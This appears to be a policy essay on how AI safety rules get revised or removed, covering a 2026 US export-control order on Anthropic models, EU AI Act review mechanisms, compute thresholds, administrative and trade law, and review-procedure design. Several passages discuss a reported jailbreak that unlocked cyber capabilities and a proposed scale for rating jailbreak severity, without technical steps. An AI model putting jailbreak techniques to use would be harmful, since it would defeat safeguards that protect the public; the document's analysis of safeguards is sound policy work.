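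It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

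Commerce could reply that a foreign company might copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the export rules don't treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though someone can laboriously work out the source code from it.

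The procedure did not require Commerce to publish any evidence. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the public saw the letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had undergone no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

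Neither Mayer Brown's nor Harvard Law Review's account of the letter mentions an expiry date. Anthropic could apply for licences or negotiate, and a court challenge was also possible but slower. The 2018 export-control statute exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions under it from the usual judicial review, but a challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made that argument in a lawsuit on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later.

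Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the reversal but said on LinkedIn that the administration's record showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. His criticism holds even if the security concern was real, because without written findings nobody could tell what Anthropic had to fix or whether it had fixed it.

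### Why Commerce lifted the controls

Commerce might have lifted the controls because the evidence failed, because Anthropic improved its safeguards, or because the company made concessions. The department never publicly said the original claim was wrong. Lutnick wrote that his staff had spent two weeks working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". According to The Next Web, he also said Anthropic had promised in return to look for security problems and deal with them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use.

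The improved safeguards are a plausible reason for the reversal because, by Sacks's account, the government had asked for a fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, another former export-control official, expected this kind of settlement but warned that no such fix is permanent. However, the classifier cannot explain why Mythos 5 came back first, because Mythos has fewer safeguards. Commerce apparently dealt with that model by choosing who could use it.

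Officials also seem to have lost confidence in the original claim. The government reviewed Amazon's report with Anthropic and Amazon for two weeks. If that review had confirmed that Fable could supply a cyber weapon, Commerce would probably have wanted more than a classifier aimed at one technique before restoring public access. This is only an inference, which Commerce could confirm or refute by publishing its assessment.

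The Next Web describes the concessions as what Anthropic gave up to get the models back online. Some continued work that Anthropic was already doing with the government, so it probably gave up less than the list suggests. The same article notes that several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of falling behind foreign rivals. On that view, Commerce abandoned the order partly because of its drawbacks.

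Of the five grounds for revision, "met by another safeguard" fits the official account best, though Anthropic's concessions were also part of the settlement. The evidence may also have failed, but we can't tell from the public record how much that mattered. The reason for the reversal affects whether Anthropic should keep the new classifier. If Commerce lifted the controls because of the classifier, removing it would bring back the original concern. Anthropic could safely have stopped blocking the technique if Commerce had decided it was harmless.

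### What stayed behind

Anthropic had responded to the order by blocking the technique with a new classifier, although by its account the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work. It kept the classifier, which interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often until the company loosened its cybersecurity safeguards in September. In its later description of the safeguards, Anthropic classifies the search for flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, and says it expects to allow many such requests.

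Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before release
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

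Anthropic gave no end date for these commitments. Most of them would be useful even if Amazon's report had been completely wrong. For example, officials who had already tested a model thoroughly could check a new claim about it in days. But Anthropic made the commitments while the government's order was keeping its best models off the market, so its agreement is poor evidence that it would have chosen them all freely.

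### A scale for rating jailbreaks

During the dispute, neither side could point to an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and Anthropic published an early version in July. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

| Part of the scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
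| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique |

The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets level 0 without further scoring. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell just before then would have scored high, but one that reveals it today scores zero, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

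If Anthropic's tests were accurate, Amazon's jailbreak would also have scored zero. Sacks would presumably have disputed that, but the dispute would then have been over whether other available models could do the same thing, which officials could have tested before sending the letter.

Still, the scale might not have changed the decision. It is an industry proposal that cannot bind the Commerce Department, and Anthropic drafted it knowing how its own case would score. Testers could score a technique too low if they looked only at the flaws it had already revealed, without trying it on harder ones. Because the scale compares each jailbreak with current tools, a dangerous ability would score zero once enough models had it. The scale would probably have helped only if officials had trusted whoever did the scoring.

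In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a very similar scale. It scores the same four qualities from 0 to 3 and gives capability gain the most weight, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The Forum stresses that a zero means developers should handle the jailbreak through their standard practices, not that it is harmless. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

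## What do laws require when the reason for an AI rule falls away?

The US Commerce Department restricted two Claude models in June 2026, then lifted the restriction, without publishing its evidence. Most rule-makers have less freedom and may have to review a rule every year or publish their reasons for changing it. But very few laws require anyone to remove a rule when the reason for it no longer applies.

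### Changing the European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices and sets requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight, for listed high-risk uses. The list includes screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models.

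The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can change some parts of the EU AI Act without new legislation, such as the list of high-risk uses and the threshold for systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). Most other changes need a new law, passed by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.

| Change | Who can start it | What they must show | How long it takes |
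|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a use from the high-risk list (Article 7) | The Commission | The use no longer poses any significant risk, and removing it would not reduce overall protection | A yearly assessment, then three months for objections, or six if extended |
| Changing the computing threshold (Article 51) | The Commission | The threshold no longer reflects the state of the technology | No fixed schedule, then the same period for objections |
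| Contesting a model's classification under the threshold (Article 52) | The model's developer | The model is an exception that poses no systemic risk | The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and argue its case then |
| Reassessing a model that the Commission designated individually (Article 52) | The model's developer | Objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation | A six-month wait before asking, and no deadline for the answer |

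The Commission can add a use to the list only if it finds that the use is at least as risky as those already listed, but it can remove one only if it finds that no significant risk remains. A use could therefore become safer than everything else on the list and still stay there. The Commission must consider how much people benefit from the use, but it can't remove the use merely because the duties cost more than the harm they prevent.

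These conditions also require the Commission to show that the risk has gone before it removes a system from the list. Suppose the EU had listed software for screening job applicants because one study found discrimination. If large trials later showed that such software does not discriminate, and it posed no other significant risk, the Commission could remove it. If the study only turned out to be flawed, the Commission wouldn't know whether the software discriminates, so it couldn't conclude that the risk had gone.

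A company has a quicker option if its own system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The company can then decide for itself that the system is not high-risk, even though its use is listed, but it must document that decision and register the system. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption.

According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must assess the AI Act's high-risk list and list of banned practices once a year, and evaluate other parts of the Act by August 2028 and every four years after that. It adopted its first yearly report before the duties for high-risk uses had taken effect, so it had no experience of compliance to learn from. The European AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, can recommend changes to either list on its own initiative but cannot make them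 itself, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

Developers have a larger role when the dispute is about a single model. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer can request reassessment after six months and, if the Commission keeps the designation, again six months later. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess. Six months is a long wait in an industry where Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 12 weeks.

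A new trial showing that a model gives no uplift would clearly count as a reason that has arisen since the designation. The answer is less clear if the Commission's original evidence was flawed. A developer could argue that the discovery of the flaw is itself new. It could also challenge the designation in the EU's courts, but would normally have to do so within two months.

The right to request reassessment covers only models that the Commission designated individually. A developer whose model crossed the computing threshold can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the developer can rely on evidence about the model's capabilities. Article 52 gives that developer no express right to contest the classification again if better evidence appears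 later.

### The 2026 delays

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change the provisions in the table above, but it postponed the duties for high-risk AI. Duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

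Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date for the high-risk AI rules could significantly increase the cost of compliance. They did not claim that high-risk AI had turned out to be safe. They gave different reasons for other changes in the Omnibus.

| Change | Lawmakers' reason | Closest ground for revision |
|---|---|---|
| Later dates for high-risk duties | Late standards and authorities would make compliance too expensive | Abandoned for cost, but only for a time |
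| A power to limit duties for some regulated products | Other EU safety laws protect people at least as well | Met by another safeguard |
| A weaker duty to teach staff about AI | A strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones | Abandoned for cost |
| A narrower definition of a safety component | The old definition could cover more systems than the risk justified | Outdated wording |
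| A ban on AI tools that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent | These tools had become widespread since the Act's adoption | Outdated, and therefore tightened |

The postponed part of the Act includes Article 7, so on a literal reading the Commission cannot remove a use from the list until December 2027. This does little harm by itself, because companies don't have to meet the duties before then either. But the Commission will have to do more of its yearly reviews without evidence from practice.

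The Omnibus also added a provision for reopening some cases when the facts behind a decision change. When the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the Act, investigates an AI system, the company can offer commitments that the office then makes binding. The office may reopen the case if any of the facts behind its decision materially changes, or if the company gave it incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Safety orders could include a similar clause, although this one allows the office to reconsider and does not require it to.

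### Reviewing without adapting

Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) argues that the EU can detect when a rule is failing but has no reliable way to respond. Schrepel, a law professor, compared eight EU digital laws, including the AI Act, against 14 criteria for adaptability. Only the Commission can start a revision under any of these laws, and six contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make reviews optional in practice. The AI Act requires yearly reviews, which Schrepel considers far too slow, and no discovery or technical breakthrough automatically leads to a change.

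Article 7(3) lets the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list, and the Omnibus lists removal among the Commission's powers. He is therefore wrong to say that the Commission can only add uses. But removal has stricter conditions than addition, so his complaint that the Act tends to adapt in one direction is still reasonable.

Stability also has value. Companies that prepared for the August 2026 deadline spent money that slower rivals could postpone spending, and if the EU keeps moving dates, more companies will wait next time. If many groups could reopen a rule, industry would have more chances to weaken it. The objection period slows changes, but it lets Parliament and national governments block political choices that the Commission presents as technical updates. Schrepel partly agrees. He would keep basic rights and liability rules stable and let technical details change faster.

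The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 and it became law eight months later, so the EU can change the Act quickly when enough governments and companies want it to. However, those governments and companies were mainly worried about deadlines and burdens. A study showing that a single use doesn't belong on the high-risk list would probably get much less political attention.

### Computing thresholds

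Some rules go out of date because they measure danger indirectly. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as shown in the copy of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A common estimate for language models is

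operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling both numbers gives 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

Computing power was a sensible proxy when EU negotiators agreed on this threshold in December 2023. Models trained with more of it had generally been more capable, and developers can estimate the amount before training starts. Tests of dangerous abilities were immature and could only be run once a model existed. A high threshold also spared small companies. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that computing thresholds are useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but regulators shouldn't rely on them alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

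The link between computing and danger has since weakened. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that rate continued, it halved four times between December 2023 and August 2026, so a developer could then get the performance that once took 10²⁵ operations with about 6 × 10²³, far below the threshold.

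The Chinese company DeepSeek had already shown the problem in January 2025, when it released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best publicly available model on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, training the base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. R1 also got some of its ability from working through problems at length before answering, and the computing it uses while answering does not count towards the threshold. Developers can also use distillation to make a small model more capable.

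A fixed compute threshold can miss small models that have become as capable as the large ones it was meant to cover. As chips get cheaper, it also covers more models that are no better than what rivals already offer and so add little risk. Moving the threshold in either direction would reduce one error but increase the other.

The Commission is supposed to update the threshold as technology changes, but the 2026 Omnibus did not change it. EU law handles models that the threshold misclassifies mostly through exceptions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria that include its test results and number of users, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller, more efficient version of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose under the guidelines,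 although this doesn't make it a systemic risk.

California's SB 53 covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. Only the legislature can adopt the recommendations, and the law sets no date for it to do so.

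### Duties to explain a revision

SB 53 regulates how a company explains a change to its own safety framework more than the change itself. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material modification, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company that claimed to have refuted a threat model when its own tests showed the opposite could be breaking the law. A company that honestly said it had dropped a safeguard to keep up with a rival would have met the duty to give a reason.

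The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. When they change a framework, they must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days, though the public may not see all of this.

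As Zhu points out, neither set of rules requires a company to identify every commitment it has changed. Suppose a developer loosens its biology threshold, ends outside testing and doubles the time between its own tests, then writes that it has "updated its biology measures in light of new research". The research might justify the looser threshold, but readers would not learn about the other two changes or whether the research supports them. Zhu finds that companies fail to identify most material changes, which suggests that this problem is common.

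A redline shows every edit but doesn't explain which ones matter or why the company made them. To judge whether a revision follows from the evidence, a reader needs a list of changes with a reason for each. In Zhu's sample, companies that listed more separate items left a smaller share of their changes unidentified, although he studied only eight revisions with published accounts.

Readers also need the old text. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the site hosting it no longer had the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them there. He also found nine cases in which developers had replaced a file with changed text under the same web address or version label. SB 53 might not cover small edits of this kind, since it doesn't define a "material modification" and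 the company makes the first judgement about what counts.

### Reasons that a court can reject

US agencies have a stronger duty to explain themselves because judges can overturn a badly explained decision. The leading case concerns a 1977 Department of Transportation rule that required new cars to protect people automatically, with either airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves. The department's highway safety agency rescinded the requirement in 1981, before it took effect. The agency said it could no longer be confident that the requirement would save enough lives to justify the expense, because carmakers planned to use automatic belts in almost all cars and drivers would be able to detach them.

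In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had acted arbitrarily when it rescinded a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. An agency must give a reasoned analysis when it rescinds a rule, as it must when it adopts one. All nine justices criticized the agency for failing to consider requiring airbags alone. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, since many people might leave a belt fastened if detaching it took effort.

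Nobody had refuted the threat model in that case, because people were still dying in crashes. The agency doubted *e*, the share of the harm that the rule would prevent, and the Court expected it to consider a better rule before dropping the rule entirely. The justices also didn't accept uncertainty alone as a sufficient reason for repeal. A US agency that had required developers to block dangerous biology answers couldn't repeal the requirement just because the evidence was inconclusive. It would have to explain why inconclusive evidence favoured repeal, and why a narrower block wouldn't be better.

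The Court limited this duty in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), which concerned a stricter policy on swearing in broadcasts. An agency that changes a policy normally needs only to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. It doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. But it must give a more detailed justification if its new factual findings contradict those behind the old policy, or if people have come to rely heavily on that policy.

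An agency that says a threat model is false must explain why its earlier findings were wrong. If it instead accepts the danger but says it now gives more weight to innovation, it may have less to explain. An agency with weak evidence of safety might therefore prefer to present its decision as a change of priorities, which would at least make the real reason for the revision easier to see.

American law can also require an agency to reconsider a rule it wants to keep. Anyone with an interest in a rule can petition for its repeal, though the agency has no fixed deadline for answering and courts rarely overturn a refusal. *Geller v. FCC* (1979) was an exception. The Federal Communications Commission had adopted cable television rules largely to help Congress reach a compromise on copyright. After Congress passed a copyright law in 1976, an appeals court ordered the commission to examine whether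 the rules still served the public, but did not repeal them itself.

These duties come from the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers federal agencies but not Congress, the president or a company's own safety framework. Congress has also exempted some agency decisions from ordinary judicial review, including most decisions under the export-control statute.

### Executive orders

A president can revoke a predecessor's order without giving any reason. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The companies had to describe how they protected the models' weights and what their safety tests had found.

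President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in a document that also cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders and actions. In it, he criticized the previous administration's policies in general terms but gave no specific reason for revoking the AI order. In another order three days later, he described certain existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and told officials to find and undo actions that conflicted with his new policy. The reason for the revocation is best described as competition. Trump cited no evidence in either order about whether powerful models were dangerous or whether the reports had been useful.

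The revocation may not have been a mistake, because the reports might have told officials very little. But the order required reporting and did not limit training or release, so Casper and colleagues' argument for process rules counts against revoking it.

The reporting duty was easy to remove because it had not been made a regulation. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports a regular requirement, but it had not finalized it when Biden left office. If it had, the new administration would probably have had to go through a formal process to repeal it and give reasons that could survive in court. For the same reason, Biden had been able to impose the original duty quickly, without the public consultation that a regulation normally requires.

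### Provisional measures in trade law

World trade law contains one of the most developed tests for precautionary rules. The SPS Agreement, a World Trade Organization treaty, covers measures that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as contaminated food and pests. Governments may not keep such a measure without sufficient scientific evidence, with an exception in Article 5.7 for provisional measures. A government that relies on the exception must meet four conditions:

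- the scientific evidence is insufficient to assess the risk
- the government bases the measure on the relevant information that is available
- it tries to obtain the information needed for a more objective assessment
- it reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time

The treaty doesn't define a reasonable period. In a 1999 dispute over Japan's tests on imported fruit, the WTO's Appellate Body said the length depends on the circumstances, including how hard the missing information is to obtain. Japan lost partly because it could have collected the information fairly easily but hadn't.

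These conditions are a compromise between precautionary measures that never end and ones that could be ended at once for lack of proof. Article 5.7 lets a government act without proof as long as it keeps looking for proof. Under a similar rule, a developer could keep blocking biology answers but would have to fund or support trials that might show the block is unnecessary.

A trade dispute over beef concerned when new evidence should unsettle an old conclusion. The EU had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and lost a WTO case over the ban in 1998. In 2003 it made the ban permanent for one hormone and provisional for five others, arguing that new research had left the evidence on those five insufficient. International bodies had already assessed the risks of most of the five. A WTO panel ruled that evidence once considered sufficient could become insufficient only if a "critical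 mass" of new findings called basic scientific knowledge into question.

In *US – Continued Suspension* (2008), the Appellate Body rejected that standard as too strict. New evidence from a qualified and respected source could be enough, even without a scientific revolution, if it cast doubt on whether the existing research still allowed a sufficiently objective assessment of the risk. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the EU's evidence was enough, and in 2009 the EU and the United States settled the dispute by agreeing on more access for hormone-free beef.

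The new evidence in that case pointed towards danger, but the same standard could apply to evidence of safety. A credible laboratory trial that found no uplift would be enough to reopen an official finding that chatbots help novices make weapons, though not to establish that they don't. The low standard makes sense because meeting it leads to a new assessment and doesn't directly add or remove a rule.

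The SPS Agreement doesn't cover chatbots. Only governments can bring a case under it, and enforcement is slow. The beef dispute took more than a decade, and the Appellate Body lost the ability to hear new appeals in December 2019.

Another WTO treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, goes further by requiring removal. Under Article 2.3, a government may not keep a technical regulation on goods if the circumstances or objectives that led to it no longer exist. The government must also replace the regulation if changed circumstances allow a measure that restricts trade less. This could apply to rules for AI in physical products, such as cars and medical devices, but it is doubtful whether an online chatbot counts as a good.

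## What review procedure removes bad rules and keeps good ones?

Most AI rules lack the conditions that trade law places on provisional measures, so whoever writes a rule has to decide what will start a review, who will carry it out, and what happens to the rule if the review never happens.

### What happens if nobody acts

People often skip reviews, so it matters what happens to a rule when no one reviews it. Under a sunset clause, the rule expires on a set date unless someone renews it. Under a scheduled review, someone must reconsider the rule by a set date, but it stays in force if they don't. An evidence trigger is a finding, such as a laboratory trial showing no uplift, that is named in advance and starts a review. Planned adaptation, a term from *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), combines a commitment to reconsider the rule with an organized effort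 to produce the evidence reviewers will need.

| Design | If nobody acts | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | A needed rule lapses, or legislators renew a useless one out of habit |
| Scheduled review | The rule stays | Reviewers miss the date, or write a report that changes nothing |
| Evidence trigger | The rule stays | Nobody runs the study that could produce the finding |
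| Planned adaptation | The rule stays, but researchers keep producing evidence about it | The money for research runs out |

A sunset clause removes a rule unless someone renews it, so it suits a restriction that is burdensome, poorly supported and easy to restore, such as an emergency block on a popular chatbot feature. It suits a ban on releasing a model's weights much less well, because one missed renewal vote could allow a release that nobody can undo.

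A rule can also combine these designs. *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) recommends starting a review when a measurement crosses a set level, when a scheduled date arrives, or when there is an emergency. At each scheduled review, regulators would have to either propose a specific change or explain in writing why the rule should stay as it is, though they could still keep a bad rule.

### How sunsets and reviews have performed

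In July 2023 the US government lost its authority to enforce security standards at chemical plants that terrorists might target, though nobody had shown that the threat was gone. Congress had not renewed the programme in time. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a senator objected to a quick vote in the Senate.

Sunset clauses can also fail to remove rules. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 was due to expire after six months. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it for a quarter of a century, then replaced it with a permanent law in 2000. The threat of terrorism was real throughout, so some of those renewals may have been justified.

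In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier explains how temporary laws become permanent. Legislators win over opponents by promising a proper review later, but when the review comes due, the politics have changed or the evaluation leaves out something important. Frazier still favours sunset clauses for AI if legislators set the renewal criteria in advance and independent researchers help apply them. Without clear criteria, companies have to guess whether a law will last long enough to be worth preparing for.

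The record of retrospective reviews, in which an agency re-examines rules already in force, is hard to interpret. Frazier reports that nine US agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or eliminated text 90 percent of the time. Neither finding shows whether the agencies changed the right rules. Frazier's suggestion that as many as 90 percent of rules may need reform doesn't follow from the later study, because agencies may have reviewed the rules they already wanted to change, and clarifying a sentence counted the same as repealing a rule.

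McCray and colleagues examined 32 US initiatives for revising old rules, mostly on the environment, health and safety. They found only five that qualified as planned adaptation, which means gathering new evidence and using it to revise rules. Six of the rejected initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence. Others gathered evidence but did not use it to revise their rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how well its rules worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule. The search was informal and is now more than 15 years old, so the exact count matters less than these patterns.

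The most developed of the five programmes sets limits on air pollution. By law, the EPA must review each limit every five years. Its scientists summarize the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary before policy officials consider changing the limit. Congress also paid for ten years of research on airborne particles, timed to inform the coming reviews. When studies showed that smaller particles did the most harm, the EPA switched from measuring all visible soot to measuring particles under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5.

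These reviews led the EPA to tighten some limits and relax others, which suggests the process did not simply favour one side. But the EPA repeatedly missed the five-year deadline. It began several reviews only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed, so the deadline was useful mainly because outsiders could enforce it.

In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide what to do about it. After cargo doors failed on some DC-10 aircraft in 1974, critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting its accident investigators' recommendations. Congress made the investigators independent the next year. The regulator's staff can help with an investigation but can't take part in deliberations about what caused the crash.

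McCray and colleagues also found that agencies rarely choose planned adaptation on their own initiative. Officials told them that re-examining old rules takes money from writing new ones, and changing course can look weak or unprincipled. Even groups that dislike a rule may not want to reopen it. The researchers speculate that companies prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing, and that public-interest groups fear they would lose repeated disputes with better-funded companies.

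Reviews risk capture, in which the regulated companies come to control the process that regulates them. Schrepel wants reviews to be able to tighten or loosen a rule, because a process that can only tighten rules leads to over-regulation and one that can only loosen them makes capture more likely. That helps, but a process that can do both can still be captured if only one side can afford to take part.

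### A procedure for AI rules

The procedure below combines a fixed review date, reviews triggered by new evidence, and an already funded study. Each step is based on a precedent or a known failure, but nobody has tested the whole procedure on an AI rule.

1. Record the threat model when adopting the rule, along with the findings that would refute it. The record should state how much uplift would matter, so that nobody can choose the figure after seeing the results. Frazier cites a similar proposal by the economist Joseph Aldy, who wants US agencies to include a plan for reassessment in the text of major rules.
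2. Commission a test with enough statistical power to detect that amount of uplift, and start it immediately. McCray and colleagues point out that people have little reason to study a question once officials treat it as closed.
3. Have someone judge the results who neither wrote the rule nor gains from keeping or removing it. This judge should decide only what the evidence shows, and leave the choice of policy to others.
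4. Check for other justifications. Anyone who proposes one should have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to set out its own chain of claims.
5. Narrow the rule before removing it, unless the evidence is strong enough to justify removing it all at once. Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, describes a similar approach to new medicines, in which regulators first approve a drug for a limited group of patients, watch the results closely and then adjust the licence.
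6. Monitor what happens, by continuing to test the remaining safeguards and reviewing samples of the newly allowed requests.
7. Keep the means to reinstate the rule. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe must be able to reduce the risk within a month of seeing it rise. They chose a month only as an example, and a developer could set a shorter limit for a classifier that it can simply switch back on.
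8. Publish each change with its real ground for revision. A decision to keep the rule needs a published reason too.

### One rule from adoption to reopening

Suppose a developer's chatbot refuses all questions about making and purifying a family of toxic chemicals. The developer adopts this rule in January because tests cannot rule out that the chatbot would help a novice make the chemicals. The developer records that the block would be justified if the chatbot raised novices' success rate at the laboratory work by 20 percentage points. An outside panel approves that figure before anyone collects data.

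The developer then pays a university to run a trial with harmless chemicals that require similar techniques. The university expects 20 percent of novices to succeed using only the internet. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise to 40 percent, it needs about 105 people in each group. It also runs a small pilot to check the 20 percent figure, since a wrong guess weakened Hong and colleagues' trial.

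The results arrive in September. In the internet group, 22 of the 105 participants succeeded, compared with 24 of the 105 who also had the unrestricted chatbot. The difference is about 2 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 9-point decrease to a 13-point increase. The panel therefore finds that the data are inconsistent with the 20-point increase on which the rule depended, which is more informative than reporting "no significant effect". A smaller benefit remains possible.

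Someone who thought there was a 30 percent chance of a 20-point increase should now put it at about 4 percent. If the stakes are similar to those of the biology block in the earlier example, that estimate supports narrowing the rule rather than removing it. The check for other justifications also supports narrowing it. A member of the safety team notes that the block also stops trained chemists from getting help with large-scale production, which a trial of novices could not test. The developer writes a threat model for trained chemists and commissions a separate test.

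In October the developer begins answering textbook questions about these chemicals for everyone. For three months it also answers practical laboratory questions from chemists whose employers it has verified, but it still blocks questions about large-scale production. Outside chemists review a sample of the newly allowed answers, and engineers keep the old classifier ready to restore within a day. In a published notice, the developer gives its reason for the change as "refuted, for novices using this model" and says that the threat from trained chemists is untested.

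In December the developer finishes a more capable model that can watch a video of an experiment and point out mistakes, so the September finding may not apply to it. The university recorded 100 common errors during the trial, and the developer asks both models to diagnose them. The old model gets 30 right and the new one gets 74. The improvement removes one likely reason the novices failed, though it doesn't prove that the new model would help them succeed.

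The developer therefore releases the new model with the original block and keeps the narrower rule for the old one. The ground for restoring the block is "outdated", because the evidence against the threat model came from a weaker chatbot. The restored block is a precautionary measure with its own trial and a review date in six months. To make it harder to renew the block out of habit, the developer may extend it past that date only if the panel confirms that the trial is under way and says when to expect results. Otherwise, the developer must narrow the block to match the old model's rule.

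### Binding commitments and revisable ones

This procedure depends on the developer following it when the answer is inconvenient. The dispute over Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause centred on whether a company can credibly promise to do that.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) defends the change. Karnofsky led the rewrite at Anthropic and had earlier written the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments. He thinks it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but that people had started to treat any loosening as dishonourable. He argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to write rigid rules that will still make sense years later. A company bound by a bad rule may waste its safety staff's time, follow the wording while ignoring the purpose, and turn people against safety rules in general.

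Karnofsky also says he felt enormous pressure under the old policy to conclude that models were below the higher thresholds, because declaring that a model had crossed one would have required Anthropic to pause for what might have been years. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. In reply to the complaint that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, he says he began pushing for this revision in February 2025 and it took a year of hard work.

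One of the critics in the comments below his post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He said people had relied on this, for example by assuming that Anthropic would protect its models from Chinese government hackers. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom the commenter had quoted, replied that he had been explaining what the policy said at the time, not promising that it would stay the same. "That's not how commitments work," the commenter answered. He compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

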